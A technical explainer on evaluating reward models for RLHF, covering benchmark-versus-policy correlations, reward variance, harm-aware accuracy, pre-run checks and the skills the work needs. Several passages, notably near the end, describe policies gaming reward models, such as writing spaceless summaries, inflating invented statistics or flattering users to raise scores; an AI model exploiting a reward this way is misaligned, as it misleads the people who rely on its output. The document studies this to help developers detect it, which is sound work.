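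The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and did best in best-of-N sampling. Yet the top one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points under PPO. The mismatch between the reward model's starting model and the policy's was fairly small, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

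The prompts used in PPO also affected the policy. Reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs produced worse policies when PPO used the Tülu prompts. Adding the Tülu pairs to the reward models' training data brought the policy's score back to about 60, so the Skywork pairs themselves were not the problem.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched models scored highest on the benchmark and trained the worst policies. For the same 14 models, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-N results. The pattern was similar with RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the human preferences from Chatbot Arena, so it isn't specific to one benchmark. But all the runs started from one policy, and the experiments don't explain why lineage matters so much.

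NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models trained policies that scored higher on the ArenaHard chat benchmark, after correcting for style. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much steadier, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher. A higher RewardBench score did not always go with a better ArenaHard result, and the paper gives more weight to how easily a policy could exploit each reward model.

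### Human votes on nine trained policies

Public tests don't measure whether people like a policy's answers, so for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had users judge trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the response it scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. The researchers trained a policy on each set of pairs with DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena over six days.

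The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216 against 1178 for the starting model. On Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so those four policies may be no worse than the starting model.

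Accuracy on the human preferences in the team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, predicted these votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, 0.80, for accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, even when the reward model's average accuracy is high. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, as opposed to single responses, barely predicted the votes. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

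Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many combinations of metric and domain, which tends to inflate the best result. The relationship also depends heavily on the two Athene models. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* lists each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the votes, but only 0.28 when those two models are excluded. The experiment is good evidence that RewardBench had stopped distinguishing among top models by 2024, but weaker evidence that its replacement can distinguish among them.

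### More accurate judges, worse policies

Two papers from 2024 raised the same doubt. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on fixed data can be a poor predictor of results after policy optimization, according to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reported that better reward models don't always yield better language models.

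Raychev and colleagues studied this with generative judges in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge using Reddit votes on stories. It matched 79% of held-out votes, and they used it to label story pairs for training smaller judges. They trained some of these with GRPO to reason before giving a verdict, and others with supervised fine-tuning to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used the judges in online DPO, where the judge compares new pairs of responses drawn from the current policy throughout training.

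In seven of eight matched settings, training with the less accurate judge produced a better policy, as rated by the gold judge. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 rating points, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. By the end of the main comparison, the reasoning judge's policy had dropped to 501. At that point, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542, although that version was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the trained one. Some earlier checkpoints of the reasoning judge also produced better policies than the final, more accurate checkpoint.

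The gold judge gives only a verdict and was trained by the same method as the judges that did better, so it may share some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is therefore weak evidence against reasoning judges in general, but the drop from 803 to 501 shows how far a policy's rating can fall under a judge that is highly accurate on fixed pairs.

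Lai and colleagues found that the accuracy of generative judges correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, with the results of the policies trained with them. On HelpSteer3, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95 when the score also required judges to give the right reasons. But the judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to separate them well, even if large differences in accuracy matter a great deal.

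The range of reward models tested explains much of the conflict between these studies. Malik and colleagues included models that did worse than chance, while Frick and colleagues chose only strong ones. The studies also differ in where the responses came from. Best-of-N sampling and the DPO experiment used responses from an unchanged policy, but in PPO and online DPO the policy changes during training and keeps producing new responses, which may be unlike any in the accuracy test. A reward model can also be good for one measure of quality, such as test results, without being good for another, such as users' votes.

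### How low reward variance slows learning

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy optimization also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this with reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a given policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount satisfies

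time ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's network. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's own score.

If all the likely responses score close to the average, each training step barely changes their probabilities. Razin and colleagues also show that if the variance in scores starts out low, the steps can't grow quickly later in training.

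Suppose a policy has four equally likely responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all six possible pairs correctly. Model B gets five right and reverses responses 2 and 3. A's average score is 0.615, and its variance is

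(0.015² + 0.005² + 0.005² + 0.015²) / 4 = 0.000125

B's average is 0.55, and its variance is

(0.45² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.35²) / 4 = 0.0875

B's variance is 700 times A's. The cube root of 700 is about 8.9, so the lower bound on training time is about nine times as high for A.

A lower bound gives only the minimum time, so it does not guarantee that B is fast. The first training step can be calculated directly in the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number per response and no KL penalty. The gain in true quality is then proportional to

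Σ (score − average score) · (quality − average quality)

which is 0.01 for A and 0.22 for B. B's first step improves the policy 22 times as much, despite its mistake.

B's mistake is harmless here because B still puts the best response first. Suppose B's scores for responses 2 and 4 were swapped, giving response 2 a score of 0.9 and response 4 a score of 0.7. The first training step with B would still improve true quality 14 times as much as the first step with A. But with enough training, the policy would settle on response 2, whose true quality of 0.4 is below the policy's starting average of 0.5. A reward model can therefore improve the policy quickly at first and still lead to over-optimization.

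### What normalization changes

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without making the reward model any better at telling responses apart. Developers often normalize scores for this reason, and the effect of normalization depends on the method they use.

In the example, standard GRPO rescales each prompt's scores so that both models' scores have a variance of 1, which removes A's disadvantage. The sum for the first step becomes 0.89 for A and 0.74 for B, so the policy now learns slightly faster with A, the perfectly accurate model.

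Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number solves less of the problem than scaling each prompt's scores separately. A reward model may spread its scores widely over nonsense and insults but hardly at all over the competent answers that the policy writes, and dividing by one number changes all of these gaps by the same factor. Scaling each prompt separately can widen the gaps between competent answers relative to the rest, but it also enlarges gaps that are only noise. If A's differences of 0.01 came from punctuation, GRPO would train the policy on punctuation as strongly as on real differences in quality.

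### Testing the variance theory

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of pairs from the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from other models. They also compressed the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. To make the variances comparable, they rescaled each reward model's scores by a single factor.

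| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold, with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, a method that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy correlated with the gain at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

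The negative figures for accuracy are partly a result of the design, because two of the seven rewards had perfect accuracy and low variance. They don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Still, policies trained on the compressed gold reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, policies trained on learned reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

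A second experiment used four public reward models and policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold score because its accuracy was low. According to the researchers, their conclusions also hold for GRPO, though the example above suggests that variance should matter less when an algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt.

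Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling. This fits the contrast that Malik and colleagues found between best-of-N sampling and policy training.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on which responses the policy tends to write. In a simple model of training, each update pushes a response up or down in proportion to its probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain more probability than a rare, excellent one.

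In one simulation, an excellent response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the other 45%. The average reward is 0, so the push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the excellent response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on the mediocre one. The policy moves toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time.

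Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, the push on the excellent response rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes negative. The error helps because training now favors the best response without first favoring the mediocre one. But by the same mechanism, wrongly giving a middling score to a common, bad response can stall the policy, even if the score is too low to cause outright reward hacking.

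A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average, because the policy moves away from that response anyway. An exception is an excellent response scored below that average. Errors on very unlikely responses also matter little at first. But the proof covers only a fixed amount of training, and it requires these responses to start below a probability limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. With enough training, the policy can still find and exploit an error that it would not encounter in a short run.

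Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a harm-aware version of accuracy, in which a wrong ranking doesn't count against the reward model if every rejected response scores below the model's average for the policy's own responses to that prompt. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and measured quality with ArmoRM. The table gives rank correlations, calculated from the published results, between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold score.

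| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but still weakly. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches about 0.56 in either direction, and only the −0.89 does. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted worse than accuracy on the training prompts for all four policies, which supports testing on the prompts that training will use. Giving more weight to examples with likely responses did not consistently help.

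How well a reward model trains a policy depends heavily on the policy. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward trained the best of the 13 OLMo policies, but it made the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy far worse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama policy's answers to the untrained policy's less than 1% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in both cases, close to the middle of the group. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 13 reward models, but it produced the second-smallest gain for the larger Llama policy.

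These runs were short, with two passes through about 10,000 prompts, so they mostly measure how fast a policy improves. An accurate reward model might help more in a longer run, where resistance to exploitation matters more.

The same theory applies to verifiable rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two added rules per prompt, giving half credit for obeying only one. When one rule was much easier than the other, the policy could learn only the easy one. Rewarding the policy only when it obeyed both rules sometimes taught it both, but in about half the runs it learned neither.

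### Checks before a long training run

Since no single score predicts the outcome, a developer can test a short list of reward models in stages and stop testing a model when it fails a check. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resources required.

The first thing to check is the reward model's accuracy on on-policy responses. The developer samples two responses from the starting policy for each of several hundred training prompts and has people or a trusted grader label the better one. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points at 70% accuracy. Accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained without on-policy pairs was right 76.2% of the time on UltraFeedback responses but only 58.7% on the policy's own. Accuracy on each type of prompt is also worth checking, because accuracy in the weaker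 categories predicted the votes well in the study by Frick and colleagues.

Measuring reward variance requires no labels, only more responses, perhaps ten per prompt. The developer puts all the candidate reward models on one scale, using their scores on a shared reference set, and then calculates each model's variance within each prompt. There is no general threshold, so the variances are useful only for comparing candidates on the same policy. High variance is not a reason to choose an inaccurate model, as the results for RM-Gemma-2B showed. Low variance is less worrying if the policy optimization algorithm rescales the rewards within each prompt.

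Comparing lineages and prompts takes a few minutes, but fixing a mismatch means training a new reward model. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours per epoch to train each 8-billion-parameter reward model and 768 GPU-hours for each PPO run. Applying a leading reward model's training recipe to the policy's own checkpoint, with prompts like those planned for PPO, therefore takes much less compute than finding the mismatch during policy optimization.

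A best-of-N pilot tests the reward model's choices directly. The policy writes 16 or 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and a grader compares the top-scoring response with a random one. If the top-scoring responses don't win clearly, or if they get worse as N grows, the reward model isn't ready. On a coding test, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' choices got worse before N reached 32. A reward model that passes the pilot may still train a poor policy, since the three Llama-based reward models had the best results in best-of-N sampling and some of the worst under PPO.

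A team that has already trained policies on related reward models may be able to predict the result of a new run. *PoEM* (2026) combines existing policies to approximate the one that a new reward model would produce. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it combined policies trained with five smaller models from the same family. The combination recovered the whole gain in reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. The method predicts what the policy will do, so someone still has to judge whether the predicted answers are good. It also needs closely related reward models, since a more varied set explained much less of the new model's scoring.

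The last check is a short policy run with each of the two or three remaining candidates. People, or a grader with no training data or lineage in common with the reward models, should compare several checkpoints from each run with the starting policy. With a thousand comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. The run should continue until the win rate levels off, because a policy trained with a high-variance reward model can lead early and fall behind later. If the reward keeps rising after the win rate has started to fall, the developer has found the point of over-optimization with a fraction of the compute of the full run.

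## Which skills the work needs, and where reinforcement learning experience counts

Only the last of the checks a developer can make before a long policy run involves reinforcement learning. The others take labeling, sampling and statistics. This fits the claim that reward modelers need supervised classification skills more than reinforcement learning skills. The claim holds up well for the daily work of training a reward model, but less well for predicting how training on the scores will change a policy.

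### What newcomers heard in 2018

In November 2018 Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote a guide for software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published it as *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*. Olsson advised readers to choose a subfield that mattered to the lab they hoped to join, read a few dozen of its key papers, and reimplement a few of its main algorithms. This would take at least 200 hours. Deep reinforcement learning was one of four suggested subfields, along with interpretability and two kinds of work on robustness.

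The guide's only case study was about reinforcement learning, though. Daniel Ziegler was a strong software engineer who knew the basics of machine learning. On the advice of Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, Ziegler spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and implemented several algorithms, including PPO, which they tested on simple control problems and Atari games. Ziegler then got a job on Amodei's team.

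This preparation suited a team that worked mainly on reinforcement learning. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours Podcast episode with Olsson and Ziegler, OpenAI needed evidence that Ziegler could do the daily work. But Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics of machine learning. Olsson also recommended Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. Rahtz reproduced the paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons, so anyone who followed his example would also have trained a reward model.

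### Matching skills to tasks

The table lists the main tasks in each job, the skill each one mostly uses, and a typical mistake.

| Job | Task | Main skill | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | Auditing data | Reading examples and tracing where labels came from | Misreading the annotators' rating scale |
| | Estimating noise | Statistics and planning repeat labels | Treating a shared habit as agreement about quality |
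| | Fine-tuning | Supervised training of language models | Taking the score from a padding token |
| | Calibration | Probability and validation | Trusting 95% predictions that are right 80% of the time |
| | Error analysis | Testing explanations for wrong rankings | Blaming length when the longer answers were better |
| | Designing evaluations | Sampling, controls and choice of judge | Using the judge that labeled the training data |
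| Policy optimization | Keeping training stable | Numerical debugging | Leaving dropout on, which makes the policy's probabilities vary at random |
| | Credit assignment | Theory of value functions | Relying on a value function that is often wrong |
| | Running the sampling system | Distributed computing | Making every update wait for the slowest response |
| | Tuning the KL penalty | Weighing reward against drift | Choosing the setting with the highest reward |

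Only fine-tuning and calibration are strictly classification skills. The other reward modeling tasks are closer to measurement, and someone with a background in psychology or survey research might do them well.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, for example, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. They reported their reward models' accuracy by the annotators' confidence, recorded as a number from 1 to 9. The largest model was right on 76.5% of pairs marked 9 and about 58% of those marked 6, but it was also right on 79.5% of pairs marked 1, which puzzled the researchers. Their results include no pairs marked 5. The most likely explanation is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, so 1 and 9 both mean that the annotator was sure. A person can notice this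 by reading carefully, without knowing any reinforcement learning.

Credit assignment is the least familiar task for someone trained in classification. A reward model gives one score for a whole response, but the response contains hundreds of tokens, some of which helped more than others. PPO trains a value function to predict the final reward from each partial response, and credits a token when the prediction rises after it. Because the prediction may be wrong, PPO has a setting for how much to rely on it versus the actual reward.

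The sampling system is mostly an engineering problem. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* includes duties such as fixing numerical errors, slow response generation and hardware failures during large training runs. Knowledge of reinforcement learning theory, such as how to derive PPO, would help little with failures like a broken network connection.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert describes policy optimization as the most complex part of RLHF in machine learning terms, but says that the data going into the process matter most for its success.

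### Comparing the gains from data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by changing one part of training at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned model that averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks. They first trained it with DPO on different preference datasets, then compared DPO with PPO, and finally varied PPO's reward model and prompts.

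| Change | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the worst preference dataset to the best, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 | +9.5 |
| From one overall rating to separate ratings for each quality, in the best dataset | 60.3 | 61.0 | +0.7 |
| From DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| From a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | 62.8 | +0.6 |
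| From one dataset to a broad mix for the 13-billion reward model | 62.2 | 61.6 | −0.6 |
| Adding math and coding prompts, with the 70-billion reward model | 62.8 | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The researchers rank data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The gap between the best and worst datasets is a little misleading, because it spans more than a dozen options, while the algorithm comparison has only two. The worst dataset, Chatbot Arena votes, also made the policy much less safe and left it below its starting point. A developer who already has a good dataset can expect a change of about a point from any of the other choices. On average over five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points, the same as the gain from using separate ratings for each quality.

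A dataset's size did not reliably predict its value. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, gave an average score of 58.0, and an Anthropic dataset 17 times as large gave 58.1. Someone who can tell good labels from bad ones can therefore save a lot of training and annotation.

These results are stronger evidence that data skills matter than that reward modeling as a whole does. The broad mix raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy got slightly worse. Better reward models did help with mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues used practice problems from a math benchmark as the PPO prompts, the best policy trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 62% on that benchmark, up from 46% before PPO.

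### How much of PPO a language model needs

In 2018 a reinforcement learning agent usually started from random weights, and a large update could ruin it. PPO has several features to prevent this. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy built on a pretrained language model needs few of these features, because it already writes sensible text and gives most of the probability at each step to a few tokens.

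They removed parts of PPO one at a time. Clipping, which limits how much one update can change the policy, affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Training also worked best when it relied on the actual reward and ignored the value function's predictions of later rewards. The researchers then treated the whole response as a single action, which removes the credit assignment problem, and used RLOO. For each of k responses to a prompt, RLOO calculates

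advantage = reward − average reward of the other k − 1 responses

and makes the response more likely if the result is positive. In the earlier example with scores of 1.4, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.9, the first response has an advantage of about 1.47. The same response was 1.1 above the group average. For groups of four, the RLOO figure is always four-thirds of the distance from the average, so the two calculations differ only in step size.

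The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to reference responses from the datasets. RLOO used four responses per prompt.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO won every column even though it is simpler than PPO, which suggests a team can manage without a PPO specialist, but the PPO results look unusually weak. On dialogue, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's averaged 60.6, so PPO training may have settled on a poor solution. DPO easily beat PPO in both dialogue tests, whereas Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead of DPO on all five of their datasets, including the same Anthropic dialogue data. The models and tests differed, but how well each team got PPO to work probably explains some of the contradiction.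 Ahmadian and colleagues write that PPO needs "niche expertise" to tune.

Working out which parts of PPO were unnecessary also took knowledge of reinforcement learning. A team can use RLOO without that knowledge, but would find it harder to diagnose a failed run. The experiments did not examine over-optimization, against which a simpler algorithm offers no obvious protection.

### Preference training as classification

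DPO goes further and replaces the reinforcement learning step with a classification loss. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the usual goal of a high reward with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy for that goal is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

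r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The result is

L = −log σ( β · log( π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x) ) − β · log( π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x) ) )

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by a measure of how much likelier the response has become.

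At the start the two policies are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The difference inside σ is then 0.14, the predicted probability of the label is 53%, and the loss is 0.63. For the predicted probability to reach 69%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow about 3,000-fold from its starting value. A reward model can reach the same prediction by scoring the two responses 0.8 apart.

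This may be one reason DPO was worse at ranking summaries. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs in the same order, and the DPO policies were less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes. DPO also learns only from previously collected responses. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's advantage over DPO was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, but PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

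DPO is still good evidence that someone with a background in supervised learning can train a useful policy. They do need to choose β and watch for over-optimization, which also affects DPO.

### What employers ask for

In its advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training*, which was online in January 2026, Anthropic wanted significant experience with large-scale machine learning systems. It also listed distributed training and large data pipelines. Experience with RLHF appeared only among the things that strong candidates "may also have". This gives only limited support to the claim about reinforcement learning, because the job was mainly about building reliable systems and the advertisement didn't mention classification either.

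For its *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* role, Anthropic looked for a record of research in reward modeling, RLHF or a closely related area. Work on reward hacking and on the calibration of language model judges was a plus. The company's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* role included building tools to detect reward hacks and monitor rewards during training runs. Familiarity with reinforcement learning was optional for that role, although the engineer would see its effects every day.

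Anthropic also made reinforcement learning experience optional for its *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)* role, which was on the team that led its reinforcement learning research. The company wanted at least four years of software engineering experience for its *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* role (2025) and again treated RLHF as an extra. The optional status of RLHF in the reward model advertisement is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic hires than of what reward modeling requires.

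OpenAI was more specific in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* posting, where it wanted people with a background in reinforcement learning research. Other OpenAI roles spanned reward modeling and policy optimization. The *Research Engineer/Scientist* role in its consumer devices group combined reward models, preference data, evaluation and policy improvement. The *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* role called for good judgment about how a model should behave, which neither background guarantees.

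Job advertisements cannot show who was hired or which skills made them good at the job. They also describe the people a team lacks rather than the people it already has. For example, a team full of reinforcement learning researchers might advertise only for data engineers.

### Where reinforcement learning experience counts

Small implementation errors can ruin a policy run without causing a crash. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that matter in reproducing OpenAI's summarization work. Their reward model learned to give a meaningful score only at the token that marks the end of a response, so they recommend giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that reaches the length limit without that token. A common shortcut is to use the same token for padding and for the end of a response, but training then ignores the end token, and the model may never learn to stop.

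Even with these details in place, some runs failed. The researchers trained policies of three sizes with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. For two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the figure was below 20%. These policies had learned to write summaries with no spaces between the words. Their reward had risen more than in the other runs, so an engineer who looked only at the reward curve would have picked them over better policies.

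However, the list doesn't favor one background. Ten of the details concern the reward model, six the dataset, and six PPO. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every stage and didn't search for a better one, so PPO can work without much tuning once the details are right.

A larger challenge to the claim is that some reinforcement learning doesn't use a reward model. When the reward is verifiable, a team has to write reliable tests, build the policy's environment, and keep the training run going. Experience with preference pairs is of limited use for that work. Many developers also now use reinforcement learning in reward modeling itself, to train judges that write out their reasoning.

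Compute use has shifted in the same direction. Lambert presents an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute partly to OpenAI's decision to put post-training first.

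These shares measure computing power, which is a poor guide to the skills the work needs. Much of the compute goes into generating very long responses. Lambert reports that in one day of a Microsoft training run, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Training a reward model takes far less compute, even when the quality of the policy depends on it. Reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check also relies heavily on language model graders, so its growth creates more work for people who can evaluate them. Still, a newcomer who avoids reinforcement learning will have fewer jobs to choose from in 2026 than in 2022.

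### Foreseeing how a policy will exploit a score

The most useful reinforcement learning knowledge for a reward modeler is a sense of what a policy will do with an error. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strongly a policy can come to favor even a rare one. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has some flaw, such as an invented statistic, and the reward model scores those responses 0.5 higher than all the others, which it scores equally. With β at 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues used, the formula multiplies the relative weight of the flawed responses by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. Their share of the best policy's output is then

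0.001 × 22,026 / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) = 0.96

The policy would write a flawed response 96% of the time. An advantage of 0.5 isn't large, since those researchers' reward models gave scores with standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9. Raising β to 0.2 would reduce the share of flawed responses to 1.2%, but the stronger penalty would also suppress real improvements.

A test set is unlikely to reveal such a flaw. A thousand test pairs contain 2,000 responses, of which only about two would show the flaw. A PPO run of a million responses, the length Huang and colleagues used, would produce about a thousand such responses even if the flaw never became more common. A real run may stop before it reaches the best policy in the formula, but it has many chances to encounter the error.

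A reward modeler can look for these errors in advance by asking how a policy could most easily raise the score without improving the answer. It might add a confident claim, repeat the conclusion, praise the user or leave out anything that might be wrong. The modeler can make each change to a few hundred ordinary responses and see whether the average score goes up. Reading the highest-scoring responses from a large best-of-N sample also helps, because they show what the policy is likely to move toward.

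People with reinforcement learning experience tend to be good at training and evaluating reward models because they have watched agents exploit badly written rewards. Someone with a background in classification can learn the work fairly quickly, ideally by watching a policy exploit a reward model they trained.

### A first project for either background

The Reddit summaries used by Huang and colleagues suit a first project because the texts are short, bad summaries are fairly easy to recognize, and the researchers released their code and models. Someone with a background in reinforcement learning will probably learn more from the first half of the project, and someone with a background in classification more from the second.

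One useful exercise is to train a small reward model. The published recipe trains a supervised fine-tuned Pythia model for one pass through about 93,000 pairs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000003. A useful check before the full run is whether the model can memorize ten pairs. Average accuracy on the validation pairs should be about 63% with 1 billion parameters and 67% with 2.8 billion. A competent result is within one percentage point of these figures on three different seeds, or comes with a tested explanation of the difference.

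To measure label noise, the newcomer relabels 200 random pairs without looking at the original labels. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time on this kind of task, and with 200 pairs the standard error is about three points. The newcomer then gives a range for the highest accuracy a model could reach and states the assumptions behind it. To test a method for finding bad labels, the newcomer can reverse 1,000 randomly chosen training labels and retrain. The method works if the reversed pairs are several times as common among the pairs it flags as in the whole dataset.

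The newcomer should break down the reward model's accuracy by the annotators' confidence and by the difference in length between the summaries, and compare it with the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer summary. The dataset's summaries of news articles show whether the model works on text unlike its training data. The best evidence of a good error analysis is a correct prediction, so the newcomer uses the findings to pick 200 new pairs on which the model should be more accurate and 200 on which it should be less accurate. A gap of ten points or more between the two sets would be hard to explain by chance.

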